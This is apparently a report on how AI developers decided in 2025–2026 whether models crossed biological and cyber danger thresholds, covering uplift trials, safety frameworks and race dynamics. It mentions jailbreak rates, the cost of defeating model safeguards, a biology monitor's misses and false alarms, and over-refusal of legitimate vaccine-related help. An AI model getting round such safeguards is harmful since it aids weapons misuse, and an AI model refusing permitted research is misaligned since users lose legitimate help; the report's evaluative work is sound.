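The biological threshold leaves much to that judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI did not say whether a High model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, the lower figure would mean one success, which might be enough for a catastrophe. No affordable trial would detect a rate that low.

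### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was the first of the three to act, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never before applied to a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons because it thought their consequences could be the largest.

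Its most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet-only score |
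|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's multiple was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

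The trial's small size justified that caution. If the true internet-only average was 13 points lower and the true Opus 4 average 13 points higher, the multiple would be 6.3, and if the errors were in the opposite directions, it would be 1.3. Errors that large in both groups at once are unlikely, but with so few participants Anthropic could not confidently tell whether the model was above or below its lower threshold.

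In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out a different problem with the upper threshold. Five times 25 percent is 125 percent, so if 100 percent was the highest possible score, no model could have done better than a multiple of 4, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, is also unreachable if it means a gain of 80 points. Anthropic did not explain how it derived either figure.

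The result is more worrying by the standard of Raman and colleagues, who would call a model an intolerable risk if it improved the average plan by 25 points. Opus 4 improved it by 38. If the errors in the two groups are independent, the uncertainty in that gain is about 18 points either way, so the true gain could be as low as 20. Because that is below 25, Raman and colleagues would have told Anthropic to test more people.

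Every participant made at least one critical mistake, including those who had help from Opus 4, so a better score did not mean a working plan. Anthropic also calls written plans a much weaker guide to danger than real attempts. Trials of this kind were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported one, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3.

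Anthropic's other biological tests did not all agree:

- On two long virology tasks, which the model had to complete by itself, Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 percent. Anthropic regarded anything below 50 percent as reassuring and anything above 80 percent as a sign that the model had reached the threshold.
- Deloitte's experts questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. They also found mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.
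- On 33 questions about biological weapons, the model outperformed experts on 17, far short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic and one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- On a test of virology troubleshooting, it beat the experts' average of 22.1 percent, but so had Sonnet 3.7.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, scored 55 and 64 percent on the virology tasks, which was also too high to be reassuring. Anthropic still released it under ordinary safeguards, because the model had helped participants less in the trial and the experts had found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic therefore applied "cannot rule out" based on all the evidence together, and a single unclear test was not enough.

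The tests were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model in this way, even if it had not established that the protections were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were needed and to start learning from their faults. It summarized the result by saying that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

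### ChatGPT Agent

In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach a High rating in biology (Fortune, 2025). On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first OpenAI product to receive that rating.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company "decided to treat this launch as High capability" as a precaution, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

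On most tests the model was only slightly better than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, or no better at all:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40 percent.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than any earlier model but remained below the median of 42 percent for 19 scientists with PhDs.
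- On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, it beat a score that four-fifths of the PhD experts had failed to reach, as earlier models also had, but not the experts' combined answers.
- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio ran this test.

SecureBio concluded that the model was about as capable as o3, except that it had some new abilities useful to an attacker on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields, but they also found errors that could make a moderately experienced attacker waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

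OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but it measured something different from Anthropic's. The participants were contractors trained in sciences other than biology. They took two quizzes on how to produce a biological agent, one with ChatGPT Agent and one without any AI model, and had an hour for each. ChatGPT Agent had an early version of its safeguards in place.

| Subject of the quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
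|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI had designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as a gain of 0.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary). The results make a gain that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one. They are evidence that the safeguards worked on novices for an hour. The High threshold concerns what the model could do without safeguards, and the trial provides almost no evidence about that.

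OpenAI therefore based its case for a High rating on the combined effect of small improvements. It said that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that several minor improvements could together push a model over the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with the one before might never find a change large enough to act on.

The models that OpenAI treated as possibly catastrophic differed little from those it did not. The newsletter post *ChatGPT Agent* judged the new model, which received OpenAI's strictest safeguards to date, similar in performance to o3, which was not treated this way. Less than a month later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download. The most dangerous version of that model had also performed about as well as o3 in biology.

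OpenAI used almost the same words in August for gpt-5-thinking, part of its GPT-5 release. It again said it had no definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google's finding on 1 August 2025 was weaker. A model reaches the first of Google's Critical Capability Levels for CBRN weapons if it substantially increases the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause a mass-casualty event. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each level, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes as a flag that a model may reach the level before the next round of tests.

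According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to be at the alert threshold. Google said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the capability level itself. Its response, which it called "a precautionary approach", included filters, monitoring of use and limits on abusive accounts.

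Google relied on multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions that experts assessed, and extended questioning by experts. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Google models on all of the multiple-choice tests. Its longer answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google withheld the details of the attacks it had considered. It reported no trial with novices, so there is no uplift figure to compare with Anthropic's.

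### Why "cannot rule out" became the working standard

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test can show that a model lacks something an attacker would need. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to be much help in making a virus. A rule-in test has to show that a model would enable an attack. Anthropic says rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically require trials with people. Most of its tests were rule-out tests.

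Tests meant to rule out danger work well while models are weak. Google DeepMind describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model's failure is reassuring, but a pass is little evidence that the model is dangerous. Ho and Berg reached the same conclusion about the industry's tests generally. They found that on most of the public tests, models had approached perfect scores and outscored human experts, usually after scoring below them in early 2023.

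A hypothetical example shows what is lost when that happens. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could enable an attack, and that a model that could do so passes a certain test 99 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of harmless models pass, a failure cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 0.3 percent. Most harmless models fail, so the developer can usually clear them. Now suppose that a few years later, 90 percent of harmless models pass. The developer almost always sees a pass, which raises the chance of danger only from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

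By 2025 the developers had largely lost this way of clearing a model and had nothing conclusive to replace it. The obvious replacement is to have novices attempt harmless versions of the work in a real laboratory. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small trial of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic procedures. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but the people with only the internet also did surprisingly well. The procedures may have been too simple for a model to help much. The internet-only group's success also weakened a common reason for not worrying, that laboratory work depends on skills nobody can learn from a text.

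Anthropic was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study in September 2025, but even a good study may not settle the matter. Ho and Berg note that researchers could overestimate the danger by providing a laboratory that a real attacker would struggle to obtain, or underestimate it by giving participants much less time than an attacker would take. Such studies are also slow, while new models arrive every few months. The answer matters most when a model is close to a threshold, but Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to one.

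A developer also cannot be sure that its tests have shown the most a model can do. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because users may later find better tools or ways of prompting. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a safety test is supposed to give an upper bound, and suggests adding a margin for improvements that the testers missed. A precautionary designation roughly does this, but without specifying the size of the margin.

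Anthropic had a written rule for inconclusive evidence. As it explained when it announced the decision, its policy required stronger safeguards for a model that reached a threshold, and also for any model it had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold. Opus 4 could therefore have the ordinary safeguards only if someone produced evidence that it was safe. OpenAI's framework left the decision to "holistic judgment", so later executives could decide against the caution the company chose for ChatGPT Agent.

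Outside experts mostly approved. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's High rating as an example for other developers. Ho and Berg thought the published tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they considered Anthropic "largely justified" because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. They also reported that sceptics object mainly that the tests leave out the manual skill that comes only with practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory.

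### Who pays for each mistake

A developer can overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a model is, and the two mistakes harm different people.

False alarms harm legitimate users first. ChatGPT Agent refuses to give detailed, practical help with some biology that is useful for vaccines as well as for weapons. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor that reviews its conversations about biology caught 84 percent of the dangerous content, but about 35 percent of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms so that the monitor would miss less. If false alarms delay medical research, they eventually harm patients too. OpenAI also pays for the extra computing and security, and may lose customers.

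Developers can reduce this downside. Both Anthropic and OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers fuller access, and they can loosen a filter that turns out to be unnecessary.

If a developer misses a danger, the harm falls mainly on the people an attack would kill. The developer might face lawsuits and lose its reputation, but it could not compensate thousands of dead people. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore miss dangers too often, and Ho and Berg raise the same worry about how AI companies test their models. According to Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company could not be sure ChatGPT Agent was dangerous but that releasing it without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible".

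In the worked example of a biological attack, a model without safeguards adds about 4.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people, or roughly 225 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that prevent 95 percent of these deaths would save about 214 lives a year. If the developer thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its model has the dangerous ability, the safeguards still save about 21 lives a year on average, so they are worth having unless they obstruct research that would have saved more. At a 1 percent chance, they save about two, and a filter that seriously hindered vaccine research could do more harm than good.

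The precautions taken in 2025 were easier to justify because they imposed a fairly small burden. All three companies still released their models, with added filters and monitoring. Anthropic expected only a moderate increase in computing costs and designed its filters to block a narrow range of material.

A false alarm at OpenAI's Critical level would be far more disruptive, because OpenAI would have to halt development. A company that readily accepts "cannot rule out" as a reason to add a filter may want much stronger evidence before it stops work on its best model, a choice OpenAI did not face until 2026.

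## How to read a developer's statement about a threshold, 2025–2026

In 2025, developers added safeguards to models because they could not rule out a danger. Their 2026 reports also contain outright findings and denials that a model is dangerous, and several kinds of statement in between. Small differences in wording determine what the developer has claimed and what evidence would prove that claim wrong.

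### Five kinds of statement

The table below gives a 2026 example of each kind. Two come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with strict safeguards for the public (Fable) and looser ones for vetted customers (Mythos). Anthropic wrote another in July about Claude Opus 5. The other two concern OpenAI's Astra, one from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August, and one from the system card OpenAI (2026) released with the model.

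| Kind of statement | Example | What the developer has claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached the threshold | Astra is "our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" | The model has the ability, so the rules for that level apply |
| We cannot rule it out | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra | The evidence is too weak to clear the model |
| We found no evidence | "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 | The developer looked and found nothing |
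| It does not meet the threshold | Opus 5 "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold" | The model lacks the ability, so the stricter rules do not apply |
| The risk is low | For Mythos 5.1's alignment, "low rather than very low" | Catastrophic harm is unlikely, whatever the model is able to do |

Anthropic changed its wording about known weapons between its two cards. In July it wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5 as having the ability it calls CB-1, which means being able to help people with basic technical training make such a weapon. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" that ability. The July wording describes a precaution and leaves open whether the model has the ability. The September wording is a finding that could turn out to be false, though the practical consequences may be the same.

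A developer could truthfully describe the same evidence as "we cannot rule it out" or "it does not meet the threshold". If its experts think there is a 15 percent chance that a model is past a threshold, the choice depends on whether the developer thinks the burden is to prove danger or to prove safety. A reader who sees only the verdict can also miss how close the judgment was. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

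The value of "we found no evidence" depends on how thoroughly the developer looked, which the statement itself doesn't show. If a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, works once in 1,000 attempts, testers who make 200 attempts have an 82 percent chance of finding nothing. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to 5 percent.

A developer can call the risk low even if the model has a very dangerous ability. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it released the same generation of model to the public with filters, under the name Fable 5. Such a claim depends on how well the safeguards work. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*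 (2026) reports that an attacker could defeat the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

Low-risk statements also go out of date most easily, because a new jailbreak can make one false even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI says that when it accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. A statement can also go out of date because the developer becomes less certain, as when Anthropic changed "very low" to "low" after learning how its models had behaved in earlier cybersecurity tests.

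### What the frameworks commit companies to

A statement about a threshold is only as precise as the safety framework behind it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores.

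| Part of risk management | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. The typical company could triple its score this way. This column is the most useful result in the study because it compares companies with what their rivals already promise rather than with the nuclear industry.

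No company stated the maximum risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI scored 10 percent on this criterion because it defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but gives no acceptable probability. The companies also set no measurable standard for their safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Without these numbers, claims that a risk is "low" or "acceptable" are very hard to check. In the worked example of a biological attack, safeguards that stopped 95 percent of the uplift left 25 times as much risk as safeguards that stopped 99.8 percent, and a developer could call the remaining risk low in either case.

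The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. They also checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores do not cover Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026.

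### Whether the test results support the conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices. In June 2025, he argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their test results indicated safety. On three of four biology tests, OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that o3 was close to its High threshold but below it, without saying how it had decided this or what result would have changed its conclusion.

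Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar way. It published results from six multiple-choice tests on weapons without comparing them with human scores. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or would be safe even if it were stronger.

Stein-Perlman also criticised the companies' elicitation, meaning the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. Three examples show how much this can matter:

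- Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had got 0.51 from the same model on those tasks, though Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research. When it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the success rate on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent.

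Stein-Perlman chose these as bad examples, so they do not tell us the average error. Meta's model also turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, so the company reached a correct conclusion from a bad test. The test is still a serious problem, because it would probably have cleared a dangerous model too.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. On a scale where 4.3 is an A+, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

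These grades are opinions, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the experts share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

Its factual findings are more useful than its grades. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models in the index, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

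### How developers defend vague thresholds

One of the two main reasons developers give for being vague is that precise descriptions could help attackers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic keeps a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to add protections, but shares the list only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute. Meta publishes its attack scenarios without details of how to carry them out.

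A company has good reason to keep the steps of an attack secret, but that reason doesn't explain withholding the number of experts it consulted or the score that would have changed its conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic published the multiples it used to judge its trial of Claude Opus 4, 2.8 and 5, neither of which would help someone make a weapon.

The other reason is that the science is immature. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that Microsoft prefers thresholds described in words because they "offer important flexibility" while understanding is "nascent and evolving". Anthropic admitted in its 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Google DeepMind set no acceptable level of risk for misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory.

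A precise threshold can still be a poor measure of danger. In August 2025, xAI set a threshold for biological and chemical risk under which its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions. Future of Life Institute notes that xAI did not connect this figure to any attack scenario. A model that answered 1 in 25 would pass, but if each attempt were independent, an attacker who rephrased a question 50 times would have about an 87 percent chance of getting an answer.

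If tests are too immature to support a numerical threshold, they are also too immature to support a confident statement that a model is below a threshold. A developer that gives immature tests as its reason for not setting a number should write "we cannot rule it out" more often than "it does not meet the threshold".

Mistral had a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The argument is reasonable when the customer is a bank or hospital, but an attacker would leave the controls out.

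### Do developers understate the danger or overstate it?

A developer that wants to sell a model has a reason to find it safe, and weak elicitation and control over the thresholds both make this easier. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for hacking ability. Grok 4 exceeded them, and the final version of the framework left them out. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology questions had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman observed that Anthropic later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the threshold on those questions without mentioning this problem. Neither case proves a motive, but a company that wanted to understate danger would probably act like this.

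Other critics suspect the opposite. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic published striking claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before its stock market listing. Warnings of catastrophe can also encourage regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Mistral hinted at this worry when it objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

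Both suspicions could be right about the same company, since it benefits if investors think its technology is powerful and customers think its current product is safe. So readers should look for overstatement in "it has reached the threshold" and "we cannot rule it out", and for understatement in the other three kinds of statement.

Independent testing is the best way to tell whether developers are understating or overstating the danger. They are understating it if outsiders with equal access consistently get more capability out of models than developers report, and overstating it if outsiders consistently get less. The 2025 examples suggest understatement, but there are few of them, and Stein-Perlman selected them to support an argument.

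Claims about hacking are fairly easy to check, because the makers of a program can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. An exaggeration of that size would be hard to sustain. Biological claims are much harder to check, since nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real weapon. Trials with harmless substitutes are the nearest equivalent, and the institute found none for the models it assessed.

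A company is also more likely to be understating a danger if it loosens a threshold just as its next model approaches it and gives no new scientific reason. It is more likely to be overstating a danger if it announces one but neither adds safeguards nor lets anyone examine the evidence.

It also helps to ask how a statement could harm or benefit the company that makes it. A warning about an unreleased model may do the company no harm and attract investors. Saying that a product on sale is dangerous became riskier in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, which delayed public access by about two weeks.

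These interventions make it harder to dismiss every claim of danger as advertising, although a government ban can also persuade investors that a model is powerful. Admissions against a company's interest are also harder to dismiss as advertising, so they deserve some extra trust. For example, Anthropic gained little by raising its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a product launch document.

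A company would give up even more by announcing in advance which result would stop a release, or by committing to let outside testers publish whatever they find. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

### Six questions to ask

A reader can put the same questions to any statement about a threshold:

1. Which threshold does it refer to, and which version?
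2. Does it describe the model with or without safeguards?
3. Who did the testing?
4. How hard did they try to bring out the ability?
5. What result would have changed the verdict?
6. What did the developer do next?

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold". To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of novel chemical and biological weapons.

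The meaning of a statement about a threshold depends on which version of the threshold it uses. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, shows that Anthropic had reworded this one earlier in the year. The old wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet. Anthropic had already said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and Mythos 5.1 is more capable on most tests. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have found it difficult to conclude that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold.

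The verdict is about the model's underlying ability, so Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 rather than Fable 5.1.

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the card. METR examined the model's ability to do AI research, but *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique by outside researchers, found no sign that a third party had checked the conclusion about biological and chemical risk. The reviewers estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They still agreed, based on the public evidence, that the model probably falls short of CB-2.

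*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. Reporting may improve: Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

It is less clear how hard Anthropic tried to bring out the ability. In one task, designing RNA sequences, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), while people had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the people received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. Calculating from their figures for wages and token prices gives 6 to 15 times, but money is a crude way to compare a person's effort with a model's. A more convincing check would be to give the model a larger budget and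 see whether its score kept rising.

According to the reviewers, the verdict rested mainly on experts' opinion that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a reliable sense of what it knew. No single score decided it. A model that impressed the experts in these respects would presumably have reached CB-2, but another panel might draw the line elsewhere. Anthropic said it held the judgement "with some uncertainty".

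Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Fable 5's safeguards covered both CB-1 and CB-2 dangers, even though Anthropic had judged the model to be below CB-2. If the verdict on Mythos 5.1 is wrong, an attacker using the public version would still have to get past those safeguards. The mistake would matter more if a vetted customer misused the version with looser safeguards, or if someone stole the weights.

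## How competition changed the criteria, 2025–2026

A developer that finds its model dangerous has to pay for safeguards or delay the release, while a rival may do neither. In April 2025 OpenAI set out when it could relax its own safeguards in response to a careless rival. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and gave competition as the main reason.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, worked out what this kind of pressure does to safety in a simplified race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and a team can go faster by skimping on precautions. The model uses these quantities:

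- *n*, the number of teams
- *c*, a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*
- *s*, the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
- *e*, enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster)

The team with the highest *c* − *s*, its ability minus its caution, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's caution. The race depends mostly on ability when *μ* is large, but a team gains a lot by taking risks when *μ* is small.

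Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *seε*/*μ*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

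Adding teams makes this race more dangerous because each team still gains as much from skimping on safety but is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
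| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five then cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

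Surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. The model does not cover companies publishing their safeguards, so this result is not an argument against doing so.

The percentages are meant as illustrations rather than forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a fuller model would let enmity vary between teams, include uncertain information and have the race unfold over time. Their race also ends with one winner, whereas real developers release new models every few months and a company in fifth place could cause a catastrophe. And they assumed that safety precautions always slow a team down. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly protect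 against chemical and biological misuse, at reasonable cost, so some precautions may slow a company very little.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

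The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction was supported. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was robust, but the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when the danger is to others.

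### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this
- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage)
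- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause they described does cover Critical models, although OpenAI's own announcement mentioned only a "high-risk system". But the clause is about how strong the safeguards must be, and the article leaves out its conditions. It is also unclear whether the clause would override OpenAI's separate promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

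The article also contrasts the new rules with a 2023 promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. That comparison is somewhat misleading, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's score after safeguards.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said in a LinkedIn message that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards partly answer him, but they constrain the company least when the rival is most careless. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 20 percent of the help that attackers could get from its model, and OpenAI's stop 95 percent. OpenAI could go down to 21 percent and still be more protective. If attackers can already use the rival's model, OpenAI could also argue that the change hardly increases the overall risk.

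Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less noticed way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rival models that have crossed the same threshold and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI does not require public acknowledgement of this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

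Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) criticise the framework more broadly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined what it requires and what it only encourages or allows, and concluded that it does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk. The clause may change, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

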